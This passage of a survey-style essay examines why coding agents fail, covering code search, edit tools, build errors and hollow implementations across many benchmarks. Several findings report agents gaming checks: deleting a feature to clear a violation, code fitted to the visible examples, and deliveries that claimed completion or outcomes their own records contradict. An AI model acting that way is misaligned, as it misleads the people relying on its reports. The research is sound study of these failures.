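| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% → 25% | 14% → 33% | 29% → 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% → 17% | 4% → 18% | 18% → 32% |

The resolved rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, too much to be due to chance on 100 tasks. With the extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved about as many tasks as Opus 5 did without it.

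The experiment shows that many failures arise between reading a proposal and settling on a concrete plan, but not how many arise because agents can't find the code. The file tree helps agents find the relevant files, but the interface specification also tells them what to name a new function and which values it should take. An agent that finds every relevant file can still fail a hidden test if it guesses one of those names wrong. Separating the two effects would require giving some agents only the file tree and others only the specification.

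Giving agents the file tree didn't reduce the number of turns they took either. Opus 5 took 168 turns per task with it and 166 without, and DeepSeek took 55 more with it. If the file tree saved these agents some searching, they used the turns for something else. Even with both the layout and the interfaces, the best agent failed two-thirds of the tasks, so much of the difficulty lies in writing the code.

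### Testing exploration alone

In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents find code without writing any. They gave the agents 848 issues from 203 open-source projects and asked for the code that someone fixing each issue would need to see. For each issue, the agent had to return five regions of code, each given as a file name and a range of lines, with the most useful first.

To decide which code was relevant, the researchers collected at least two successful runs by strong models on each issue and kept the lines that all of those runs had read. A language model then added a few regions that only some runs had read but that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The relevant code averaged 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, while the fixes changed only 1.4 files. This difference may help explain the low inspection precision on LoLBench, where Peng and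 colleagues count an opened file as correct only if the reference patch changes it. By that standard, an agent that opened only the 4.3 relevant files would have a precision of about a third.

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in five general-purpose scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. The agents found 64–68% of the relevant files but only 14–19% of the relevant lines. Their line precision was 49–60%, so by the ratio above they returned only about a quarter to two-fifths as many lines as were relevant. Five well-chosen regions would have covered 95% of the relevant lines, so the limit of five regions doesn't explain the shortfall. The format may explain some of it, because an agent asked to name the most useful regions may pick the central function and leave out surrounding code that it would read during a real fix.

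Step-by-step searching still worked far better than ranking code by the words it shares with the issue, which found only 8–14% of the relevant files. CoSIL, a specialised tool that searches a graph of the connections within the code, covered 79% of the relevant lines but only 54% of the relevant files, fewer than the general-purpose agents found.

The choice of model also mattered. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini each found about 65% of the relevant files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 54%, Kimi K2.6 51%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and GLM-4.7 34%. No model covered more than 19% of the relevant lines, and GPT-5.4-mini covered the most.

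Zhang and colleagues then checked whether better exploration leads to more fixes. For 150 issues, they had the same coding agent write the patches and showed it only the code regions that an explorer had returned. The agent resolved 60% of the issues when it saw all the relevant code, 41–50% when it saw the regions chosen by the general-purpose agents, and 5% when it saw random regions. Finding all the relevant code would therefore have let the agent resolve roughly 10 to 20 more issues in every 100, and about 40 would have remained unresolved.

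In a further test, the agent could see only part of the relevant code. On easier issues, the success rate stayed low when half or less was visible, then jumped between half and three-quarters, apparently because a fix needs several pieces of code together. Irrelevant code did little harm once three-quarters of the relevant code was visible, so an agent that is unsure whether a file matters should usually open it, at least when the codebase is small enough for the extra code to fit in the context window. On harder issues, the amount of visible code made much less difference, probably because the agent couldn't have written the fix anyway.

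The test varied only the visible code, so it is good evidence that missing context causes failures. But it covers small fixes, and an agent upgrading dozens of files has many more chances to miss code it needs.

### Do stronger models search less?

Strong models seem to search more efficiently, based on tool-use records from RoadmapBench. Xu and colleagues sorted every tool call by its purpose and counted viewing files and running searches as exploration. Claude Opus 4.7, which resolved the most tasks, made about 101 calls per task, and 35% of them were exploration, the lowest share of any model. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 made more calls, over half of them exploration, yet resolved fewer than half as many tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models find the relevant code sooner and move on to editing and testing.

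That may be true, but the records show only a correlation. Failure could instead lead to more exploration, since a model that writes a faulty change often has to search again. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were between 13% and 83% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. Harder tasks could also cause both longer runs and more failures.

Another possible cause is memory, since a model that saw a project during training may know where things are without looking. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some code without changing what it does. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. It also reworded the issues. The scores of four models fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. The agents also took more actions,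 and over 80% of the extra actions were exploration. On issues written after the models' release, the same disguises didn't lower the scores but still made the runs longer. Familiar names therefore save an agent some searching even when it can't remember the answer. Models may have seen RoadmapBench's public upgrades too, so differences in what they remember could explain part of the gap in exploration.

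The total number of calls predicts success no better. On RoadmapBench, GPT-5.4 averaged 163 calls and came third, while Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 36 and came last. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer counterexample. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 153 steps per task and resolved 52.6%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 29 steps and resolved 50.3%. The researchers read the trajectories and saw that DeepSeek tended to explore for longer before editing. Its lead is only four tasks out of 171, so the extra steps may not have helped, but they didn't stop it from scoring at least as well as Claude.

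GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 42.5% of Wang and colleagues' tasks in Codex, with 87 requests to the model per task, and 32.5% in Claude Code, with 135. Because the model was the same, its strength or memory can't explain the difference. But the two scaffolds differ in more than how long they let the model search, so the longer search may not be the cause. A long run can also leave planned work undone. On one task in the same study, DeepSeek V4 Pro planned changes to two repositories early on, made 769 requests and never edited the second repository.

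## Editing the right code and still getting it wrong

After an agent finds the bookshop's storage code, its edit can still fail because the tool rejects it or applies it in the wrong place. More often, the edit is applied correctly but the new code is wrong.

### How an agent changes a file

Most coding agents edit a file by replacing one piece of text with another. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes a tool that takes a file path, the old text and the new text from the model. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation, and must occur only once. If the model writes four spaces where the file has a tab, the tool returns a no-match error. If the old text occurs three times, the tool returns an error that gives the number of matches and requests more of the surrounding text. In both cases the file stays unchanged and the model can try again.

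The agent's own edits often make the old text it quotes out of date. For example, if the agent renames a variable in the storage file and its second edit quotes a line with the old name, the tool finds no match. *AT-AT* (2026), a method that uses records of past runs to improve tool instructions, added advice to reread the file and copy the exact text after such an error.

An agent can also rewrite the whole file. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes this as more robust for complex restructuring, but costly and error-prone for long files. A model that reproduces 2,000 lines to change three can easily drop or alter one of the others.

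Scaffolds offer different editing methods. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven agents and found thirteen edit formats in Aider alone, while mini-SWE-agent offers only a shell. There, the agent edits with general-purpose commands such as sed, which replaces text that matches a pattern. If nothing matches, sed leaves the file unchanged but still exits with a success code.

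*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 worked out that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, needed to sort a list of cluster centres. The sed command it used to make the change didn't match any text in the file, so nothing changed. When the tests failed again, GPT-5 concluded that its idea was wrong and switched to a worse one.

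Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how often different edit formats fail without an error message. He prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, with the correct result of each fixed in advance. He then applied the edits after slightly altering the files, as might happen after an agent reads a file but before it edits it. Edits that used line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of the files when the text had moved by one line. Edits that named a function changed a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even in unaltered files.

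Exact text replacement never changed the wrong place, but it worked in only 17.6% of the altered files. Accepting near matches raised this to 97.7% and put the remaining 2.3% of edits in the wrong place. Of the edits with several parts, 39% went wrong without an error message. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries an exact match first and then up to eight looser ones. Looser matching produces fewer harmless error messages, but the mistakes that remain are harder to notice. Althoubi chose his alterations to strain the formats, so his figures don't show how often real edits fail.

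*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents' edit commands succeeded in real runs. In SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold with a text-replacement tool, 98.8% of GPT-5's replacements succeeded on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 92.6% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. On PolyBench Verified, which has tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, the rates were 99.4% and 83.5%. The tool also makes a difference. In OpenHands, GPT-5's file-writing calls succeeded 89.0% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 66.7% on PolyBench Verified.

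Most rejected edits add only a few steps to the agent's work. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a run in which a small model called Devstral made two failed edits in a row and still fixed the bug. DeepSeek-V3 fixed the same bug with a single edit.

### How far failed runs get

Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to find out where failed runs go wrong. Their method, TRAJEVAL, compares each trajectory with the reference patch. They applied it to 16,758 trajectories from seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models with 8 billion to 480 billion parameters. The models worked on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 382 in PolyBench Verified, using SWE-agent, OpenHands and the shell-only scaffold LiveSWEAgent.

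For each run, the researchers calculated three kinds of recall: the share of the reference patch's files that the agent opened, the share of its functions that the agent saw, and the share of its functions that the agent edited. They assigned each failed run to the first stage at which recall was below 0.5:

- **Search:** the agent opened fewer than half of the files.
- **Read:** it opened at least half of the files but saw fewer than half of the functions.
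- **Edit target:** it saw at least half of the functions but edited fewer than half.
- **Edit quality:** it edited at least half of the functions, and the patch still failed the tests.

Reference patches in SWE-bench Verified change an average of 1.4 files and 2.1 functions, so the search cut-off is usually all or nothing. Recall is either 0 or 1 when the patch changes one file. If it changes two, an agent passes the search stage by opening either one.

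The table shows where three of the models failed in SWE-agent, as shares of each model's failed runs.

| Model and benchmark | Search | Read | Edit target | Edit quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 7% | 4% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench Verified | 9% | 11% | 13% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | 41% | 11% | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 19% | 41% | 9% | 31% |
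| Qwen3-Coder-480B, PolyBench Verified | 28% | 40% | 11% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B, PolyBench Verified | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 usually failed after editing the right functions and seldom because it couldn't find the right code. Poor edits accounted for 68% of its failures in both OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent. Search failures made up six times as large a share of Qwen3-8B's failures as of GPT-5's.

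Despite the different shares, GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B had similar numbers of edit-quality failures, about 111 and 115. But GPT-5 had 11 search failures and Qwen3-8B had 104. As with build errors on RoadmapBench, early failures were rare in the stronger model, so late ones make up most of its total. GPT-5 also did better at the late stage. Assuming every successful run edited the right functions, about three-quarters of GPT-5's runs that got that far passed, compared with fewer than two in five of Qwen3-8B's. The figures for Qwen3-8B are incomplete because the breakdown covers only 253 of its more than 400 failures on the 500 tasks. Kim and colleagues left out runs that ended before the agent produced steps or edits they could analyse.

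Under a stricter cut-off of 0.7, which requires an agent to open both files of a two-file patch, GPT-5's search failures rise from 7% to 18%. Its edit-quality failures fall to 56% but remain the largest group.

The 68% figure is probably too high for another reason. It should count only runs that edited the right functions, but when Kim and colleagues classified GPT-5's edit-quality failures in more detail, they labeled 21% as edits to the wrong function and 1% as no edit to the right file. Excluding those runs lowers the share of GPT-5's failures that came after editing the right functions to about 53%.

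On PolyBench Verified, failures came earlier. GPT-5 most often opened the right files without seeing the functions it needed to change. The reference patches are hardly larger, at 1.6 files and 2.4 functions, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that multilingual projects make the right files harder to find. The 99% for Qwen3-8B is a special case because the model never used SWE-agent's tools for viewing and editing files on this benchmark, and few of its shell commands searched for code. In OpenHands, 66% of its failures happened during search.

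### How agents undo their own progress

Kim and colleagues sorted 914 edit-quality failures, all from SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, by comparing the agents' edits with the reference patches. In the largest group, 40% of the failures, the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress. They call this coherence collapse and divide it into two patterns.

In the more common pattern, confused thrashing (29%), the agent edits the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survives in the final patch. One task concerned how Django, a Python web framework, reads two-digit years in dates. GPT-5 replaced the relevant lines with the wrong logic, then reworked them. Its next two edits failed because they quoted text its earlier edits had removed. It then left the file and changed unrelated database code.

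In the other pattern, near-correct corrupted (11%), the agent writes something close to the reference fix and then overwrites or spoils it, typically six steps later. In one run, the correct fix was to make Django skip a length check for text fields with no maximum length. Qwen3-32B made exactly this change, but fourteen steps later it made the same fix again, this time replacing a longer stretch of text and deleting a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

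Thrashing made up 11% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 53% in the longest quarter, though thrashing itself makes a run longer. Agents spoiled near-correct fixes about equally often in short and long runs, so an overfull context window is unlikely to be the main reason they did so.

The evidence for thrashing is weaker than for spoiled fixes. The labelling rule counts edits and compares text but doesn't check whether the edits survived, so it could label an agent as thrashing when it had tried a different repair in three steps and got it wrong. A second author labelled 100 of the failures by hand, using three broad categories including coherence collapse, and agreed with the rule on 90. In the other ten, the author saw coherence collapse where the rule did not. Changing the rule's thresholds moved the total share of coherence collapse between 36% and 56%.

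For the 97 runs with spoiled fixes, the researchers compared the agents' edits directly with the reference patch. At some point, 25 runs contained a nearly identical fix, and five contained the same fix, apart from details such as spacing, before the agent's later edits spoiled it.

### Two attempted remedies

One way to prevent this is to save a working edit before the agent can damage it. To test the idea, Kim and colleagues took the five mid-run edits that exactly matched the reference fix and submitted them for grading. All five passed, as expected, but this doesn't show that an agent could have known which edit to keep.

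In the simplest version described, the scaffold runs the fail-to-pass tests after each edit to the relevant code. A real user doesn't have those hidden tests, and the project's existing tests are little help because they usually pass on the unfixed code too. The agent could instead use its own test that reproduces the bug, provided that test is correct. The possible gain is also small, at least for these runs. The five exact fixes amount to 0.3% of the 1,607 failures in this part of the study, and adding all 25 near matches would bring the total to 1.9%.

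The researchers also told the agent when it had opened a relevant file. They first identified the relevant files from the reference patch, to measure the most such a hint could help. GPT-5's resolved rate in SWE-agent rose from 66.0% to 70.6%.

They then identified relevant files by vote instead of from the reference patch, which a user could do in practice. A file counted as relevant if at least three of the six other models had opened it during the same task. GPT-5 resolved 69.0% of tasks, including 39 it had failed without the messages, but it failed 24 it had resolved without them. If the messages had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only about half of the files chosen by the vote were in the reference patch, and the method requires several extra runs for every task.

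The test with the reference patch is more informative. GPT-5 opened at least one relevant file in 490 of the 500 tasks. It failed 29% of those 490 even with reliable confirmation that the file was relevant, so doubt about whether it had the right file explains only a small part of its failures on these tasks.

All seven models are now old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, several releases before the GPT-6 Astra that Pigott tested. Newer models may spoil fewer good edits, so these percentages are weaker evidence of how common the patterns are today than that they exist.

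### Errors of reasoning

Jiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times in mini-SWE-agent. Of the 900 attempts, 657 passed. The researchers then read the runs to trace each of the 243 failures to its earliest decisive mistake.

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete repair | 90 | 37% |
| Misunderstood problem | 71 | 29% |
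| Tests rejected a correct patch | 40 | 16% |
| Side effects or code running at the wrong time | 21 | 9% |
| Missed code that had to change | 17 | 7% |
| Tool failure | 4 | 2% |

The researchers regard misunderstood problems and faulty repairs as errors of reasoning. These errors account for 66% of all failures, or 79% excluding the 40 correct patches that the tests rejected.

Many of the faulty repairs solved only part of the problem. In Astropy, an astronomy library, Claude's task was to let users save tables with extra header rows. It changed the code that writes tables but not the code that reads them, so Astropy crashed when loading a table it had just saved.

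Misleading hints caused 27 of the 71 misunderstandings. In a scikit-learn task, a user reporting a bug suggested capping a threshold at 1. Gemini followed the suggestion, but the starting threshold must be above every possible score, so the developers set it to infinity.

The percentages are less precise than they would be with 243 independent failures, because many of the failures are repeated attempts at the same tasks. Gemini failed 24 tasks all three times, which accounts for 72 of its 82 failures. The categories also overlap. The researchers counted code as missed only if the agent had neither read nor changed it, but an incomplete repair such as the one in Astropy can also come from the agent not noticing that another part of the program matters.

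The low number of tool failures supports the figures on edit success. Agents often recovered from a rejected edit by retrying or writing a short script. In this study, they failed mainly because they chose the wrong change.

### Why studies disagree about localisation

On LoLBench, more failures were attributed to localisation than to any other kind of error. In the two studies of small fixes, missed code caused only about 7% of failures, though TRAJEVAL's figure is for GPT-5. Most of this apparent conflict comes from task size. Reference patches average 1.4 files in SWE-bench Verified and 65 in LoLBench.

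The more parts a job has, the less likely an agent is to finish them all, and the same applies to finding files. If an agent had a 95% chance of finding each file, independently of the others, it would find both files of a two-file patch 90% of the time, but all the files of a 40-file patch only 13% of the time and of a 65-file patch under 4%. It would become almost certain to miss a file even though its ability hadn't changed. The calculation is only illustrative, since files aren't independent and some of the 65 are new files that the agent must create.

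The same problem sometimes appears in small tasks. In one of the 17 localisation failures that Jiang and colleagues found, the task was to add an error-code option to every type of database constraint in Django. The models updated the main constraint code but missed one type in a separate folder for the PostgreSQL database. A change that spans dozens of files has many more places that a model could miss.

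The number of files that had to change doesn't by itself explain the low recall on LoLBench, since average recall in the calculation above would stay at 95% regardless of that number. Large, unfamiliar systems may make each file harder to recognise as relevant. Agents can also have trouble finding code when the patch is small, as the results on PolyBench show.

The studies also define localisation failures differently. On LoLBench, missing some of the affected files counts as a localisation failure. Under TRAJEVAL's 0.5 cut-off, an agent that opened 33 of 65 files would pass the search stage, and its failure would be counted at a later stage. The definition changes the result even on SWE-bench Verified. Majgaonkar and colleagues used a stricter test, which requires the final patch to change every file in the reference patch, and 33–41% of failed patches did not meet it, though the models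 they tested were also older.

Kim and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the reference by reanalysing their own runs. They expanded the reference to include functions that directly call the changed code or are called by it, along with their files, which made the set of files about twelve times larger. Average file recall fell from 76% to 29%, and nearly all the failures were reclassified as search failures, although the agents had done the same things. Most of the added files didn't need to change, so the lower recall doesn't mean that the agents missed necessary edits.

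For a small fix in a well-known Python project, better reasoning about the repair would therefore help more than better search. Large changes need both, since the best agent on LoLBench failed most tasks even when it had the file layout and interfaces.

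## Code that does not build

When an agent changes one file and overlooks another that depends on it, the first sign is often a build error. A change to dozens of files can break the build in many more ways than a five-line fix.

### How one edit stops every test

Suppose the bookshop program also handles refunds, and a function called formatPrice turns an amount into text for the customer. The agent adds a currency to the function's signature, which is the list of values it takes and the type it returns. The agent then updates the invoice file but not the refund file.

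```
// price.h
std::string formatPrice(double amount, std::string currency);

// invoice.cpp (updated)
formatPrice(total, order.currency);

// refund.cpp (overlooked)
formatPrice(amount);    // error: too few arguments
```

The build combines the bookshop's source files and tests into one program. Since refund.cpp doesn't compile, the build produces no program and every test fails, including those for invoices and storage.

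Python would load the same refund code without an error because it checks the number of arguments only when it executes the call. The invoice and storage tests would still pass. If no test covered refunds, the agent would get no warning, and the program would fail the first time a customer asked for one. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) point out in *Unreliable in Practice?* that an undeclared variable can have the same effect. They studied only compiled languages because so many different mistakes become runtime errors in interpreted ones.

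Imports are an exception, since Python executes them as a file loads. That is why the circular import in the study by Xu and colleagues stopped Falcon from loading. Falcon's main module was still loading when it imported the routing code, and one routing file then imported another by its full name, falcon.routing.converters. Python looked for "routing" in the main module, which didn't have it yet. A relative import, which starts from the current folder, would have avoided the problem.

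Builds break in several other ways. A file can't use a function from another file if that file doesn't export it or the calling file doesn't import it. Types can also mismatch, as when the refund file passes the amount as text but formatPrice expects a number. If the agent creates a new file but leaves it out of the build configuration, which lists the files to compile, the linker can't find the functions in it. Code can also call a function that the installed version of a library doesn't have. Such dependency errors made up only about 5% of the build errors on RoadmapBench.

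### The repair loop

An agent that can run the compiler reads the error message, edits the code and rebuilds until no errors remain. A build error makes the agent fail the task only if it is still there at submission. Failed builds along the way are normal for people too. *ComBench* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2026) cites a large study in which 37.4% of C++ developers' builds failed.

The loop works well on simple mistakes. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), access to a compiler cut the number of faulty programs from 948 to 334. Undefined references, where the code uses a name that was never defined, fell by 87%, and syntax errors fell by about three-quarters.

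Errors in large projects are harder to repair. Li and colleagues collected 200 compile errors from the automated build records of four C and C++ projects, including OpenSSL and LLVM, along with the developers' fixes. GPT-5, the strongest of twelve models, got the code to compile in 73% of cases, but only 41% of its patches also preserved the program's intended behaviour.

Several repairs can satisfy the compiler, and some of them are wrong. Suppose a function in a bookshop program's price.h gains a currency parameter, and the refund code no longer compiles because it doesn't pass one. The agent could make the refund code pass "EUR" every time, give the parameter a default value of "EUR", or look up the currency of the original order. All three compile, but only the last prints the right currency on a dollar refund. The error message also identifies the line where the compiler stopped, but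 the cause may be in another file. If the agent restores the old signature in price.h, the refund code compiles again, but the invoice code breaks because it already passes a currency.

One mistake can also produce many error messages. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers, classifies each failed build by its first error message to avoid counting the later ones separately. An agent that treats every message as a separate fault may edit code that was correct.

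An incomplete list of errors can also lead an agent to stop too early. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), agents repaired proposed changes to open-source projects, with or without reports from an automated checker. One change added a required parameter but left it out of four existing calls, and the checker reported only one of them. With that report, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed only the reported call in four of five runs. Without the checker, it fixed all four calls every time. The two larger models gave the parameter a default value, which made all the old calls valid. The agents had no compiler, but in a compiled language a rebuild would have exposed the remaining calls.

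Agents can also clear an error by removing the code that causes it. Wynter planted rule violations in 25 proposed changes and asked agents to fix any problems the changes had introduced. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest model, removed the violation by deleting the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. When it worked from the reports of a checker that Wynter's company sells, it did so in 17 runs, and in none once the checker also reported deleted files. The violations seldom affected the build, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents delete code to make a build succeed. But a compiler gives no warning when a feature is deleted if no other code refers to it.

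### Builds that work only for the agent

Code that builds where the agent wrote it can fail to build elsewhere. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 programming projects, mostly in C++, which they had to complete or write from scratch. The agents used models from late 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An online judge compiled and tested their 1,768 submissions. Of these, 80 (4.5%) had compile errors, while 41.9% gave wrong answers and 27.4% passed.

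Agents had instructions to compile and test their work before submitting it, so some of the 80 had probably built without errors on the agent's side. For a library that handles very large integers, agents left their own test code in the submitted file, including a main function. A C++ program can have only one, so the judge's compiler rejected the file. In another project, agents had to write a list that could hold items of any type. Their code needed to create an empty item first, which some types don't allow. C++ checks such code only for the types a program uses with it, so the error can stay hidden until someone uses a type that doesn't allow empty items.

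The 4.5% is a share of submissions, not the share of projects that never built. Agents could submit between 2 and 18 times per project and may have corrected some of the compile errors on a later attempt.

More debugging didn't reliably help. Lu and colleagues analysed runs of five models in Claude Code and found that projects on which agents took more turns tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.67). The difficulty of the projects probably explains both the extra turns and the lower scores. Build time also limits how often an agent can test its fixes. If a project takes ten minutes to build, an agent with two hours can rebuild it at most twelve times.

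Installed dependencies can also differ between machines. If an agent installs a missing library by hand but doesn't add it to the project's list of dependencies, the build works only on that machine. Setting up an unfamiliar project is difficult, especially in Python, where projects package their code in many ways and often rely on libraries written in other languages. *SetupX* (2026), a benchmark of 100 Python projects, therefore checks that the installation finished and also, among other things, that the project's modules are available, that the test tool can find the tests and that the installed versions are compatible.

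Agents still do much better at this than fixed procedures. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which an agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cut the failure rate on Python projects from 28.6% to 5.8%.

When agents edit build files, they can introduce faults that appear later. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that agents' changes introduced 364 code smells (patterns that often lead to trouble) in 66 build files and removed existing smells in 31. In 63 cases the smell was missing error handling, which can let a build script continue after a failed step and still report success.

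### Differences between languages

Strict compilers catch more mistakes before the program runs, so their languages have higher build-failure rates. Nogueira and colleagues had seven models attempt the same programming-contest problems in several languages. About 23,400 Rust solutions failed to compile, compared with 10,000 in C++ and 7,000 in Java. Rust's compiler enforces extra rules, including some about which part of a program owns each piece of memory.

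A lower rate of compile errors doesn't mean that more of the code works. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), where models translate contest programs from one language to another, 34.2% of translations into Go had compile errors, compared with 19% for Rust and under 0.2% for Python. But 31.6% of the Python translations failed while running, compared with 22% for Rust. Compile error rates also varied far more between models than other error rates did, from under 14% to about 75%. *Multi-LCB* (2026), which also uses contest problems, found that wrong answers were the largest source of failure for every model, in Python and in other languages.

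These three studies measure code written for small, self-contained problems. Wynter's agents worked inside real projects, but without a compiler. Of the repairs that had passed code inspection, 34 of 263 in Rust and 16 of 305 in C++ failed to compile. All 283 in Python, Java and TypeScript compiled, although Java and TypeScript had only two proposed changes each. In 21 of the 202 Python repairs, the agent removed the behaviour the change was meant to add.

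Build errors cause only a small share of a strong agent's failures. *BC-Bench* (2026) ran GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of 101 bug fixes in a specialised language for business software. Of the 505 attempts, 176 failed, but only 10 of those did so because the code didn't build.

### What a clean build proves

ReqMemBench, the benchmark of project takeovers in *Take It From Here*, shows that a successful build can be weak evidence that an agent has done its task. Of its 349 tasks, 37 include a project to change and tests to check the result, and in all 37 the project already builds before the agent starts. The table shows how many of the 37 passed each check when agents received a correct statement of the requirements.

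| Model | Build | Existing behaviour | Requested change | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35 | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34 | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 37 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 37 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 passed every build check and every check of existing behaviour without completing any of the requested changes. The projects built successfully before the agents started, so an agent could pass both checks by changing nothing. In one task, a client wanted the battery connector on a circuit board moved to the back, opposite the USB-C port. GPT-5.6 Sol updated the design summary to show the new position but submitted a circuit-board file identical to the original, which passed the build check.

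The 37 tasks come from only seven projects, and 15 of the tasks involve circuit boards, Word templates or reports, where the build check covers little more than whether the files are valid. When agents got the full project history instead of the correct requirements, only 58.6% of runs passed the build check. Not all of the other 41.4% contained broken code, because runs that submitted nothing within the 30-minute limit also count as failures.

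How much a clean build proves depends on how often builds fail. Since finished work has to build,

P(finished, given that it builds) = P(finished) / P(builds)

As agents get better at producing code that builds, a successful build becomes weaker evidence that they have finished the work. With correct requirements, 96.4% of runs passed the build check, so a passed build would raise the estimated chance that the change works only from 9.0% to 9.3%. For one part of a RoadmapBench upgrade, the same calculation raises the chance from 17% to about 26% for Seed-2.0-Pro, whose builds often failed, but only from 70% to 71% for Claude Opus 4.7. A clean build does confirm that no call like the one in refund.cpp still uses the old signature.

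## Missing and hollow implementations

Missing implementations made up 23% of the failed parts on RoadmapBench. Code with these gaps can still compile, and a person reading it can overlook them, especially if every function has the right name and seems to do something sensible.

### Four kinds of unfinished work

If the bookshop wants to convert prices at the day's exchange rate and email its accountant after every sale in a foreign currency, an agent might write the conversion and never start on the email. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved features from an old system to a new one and failed to carry over 100 of the 331 instructions in the old code. Of the 100 missing instructions, 42 belonged to modules alongside the main feature, 22 were database operations and 20 were rules. Another 10 connected the feature to other parts of the program, for example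 to send users an email. The old code was part of the agent's context, so the agent could see most of the instructions it missed.

The agent could also leave a stub, a function that only holds the place for code to come later:

```
double exchangeRate(std::string currency) {
    return 1.0;    // TODO: look up the day's rate
}
```

With this function, the shop sells a 20-euro book for 20 dollars. Seed-2.0-Pro left the same kind of placeholder in Optuna, where it wrote a comment instead of a search strategy. Programmers can find placeholders by searching for "TODO", but only if the agent wrote it. *A-JIT* (2026) describes a more reliable method in the programming language Bosque, which has a special construct for unfinished code that other tools can recognise.

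Hollow code looks complete but does no useful work. An agent might write a full exchange-rate lookup that the checkout never calls. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a new data-merging routine passes the agent's own test but the live service still behaves as before.

Code can also work only for the examples the agent saw. In Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), *AgentSWE*, the small model Qwen3.6 was given two example requests and had to build a program that answers business questions from databases. Its 2,073-line program looked for phrases from those two requests and ran queries written for them. The average score on the examples rose from 38 to as high as 99 out of 100. The program failed on all six new requests, and five of those failures came within a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognise the type of request.

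### Commissions graded on unseen cases

AgentSWE, published in October 2026, has 25 tasks that involve building or improving an agent. Ten are to build a new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Another ten are to add capabilities to an existing agent, such as OpenHands or Aider, and five are to raise the score of an agent that already works.

For the creation and editing tasks, the coding agent gets written requirements and two example cases. It can submit several versions, and each time it receives a score and feedback on the examples. The delivered program then runs on six unseen cases, some of which test requirements that the examples don't cover. A language model grades each result from 0 to 100 against criteria based on the requirements. A program that crashes or produces no usable output scores zero.

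Five models ran in Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average on creation, 19.1, and tied with GPT-5.5 on editing, at 31.6. Twenty of the 50 creation runs scored zero. On the five improvement tasks, no model closed, on average, more than 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

New agents usually failed visibly. Of 270 recorded runs on unseen cases, 157 (58%) failed a basic validity check, nearly all because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. Failures in edited agents were often harder to see. The table counts the problems the researchers found in the 33 edited agents the models delivered. One agent can have several problems.

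| Problem | Edited agents affected, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| New capability absent, never used or only partly carried out | 28 |
| Failed a validity check or rejected valid input | 14 |
| Made a change it should have refused | 14 |
| Fitted to the visible examples | 13 |
| Reported an outcome that its own records contradict | 13 |

A new version of OpenWiki, an agent that documents codebases, passed every validity check and reported its work complete, but left four of the five required kinds of output empty in all six unseen cases. In another delivery, OpenClaw, a personal assistant, made 53 calls through its new component on one case. The rest of the product rejected all 53, but the run passed the validity checks.

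Reading the code would not have identified the failures. A language model reviewed and scored the source code of every newly created agent without running it. Excluding agents built by Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures, the average code score was 44.2 for agents that scored zero on the unseen cases and 45.8 for the others.

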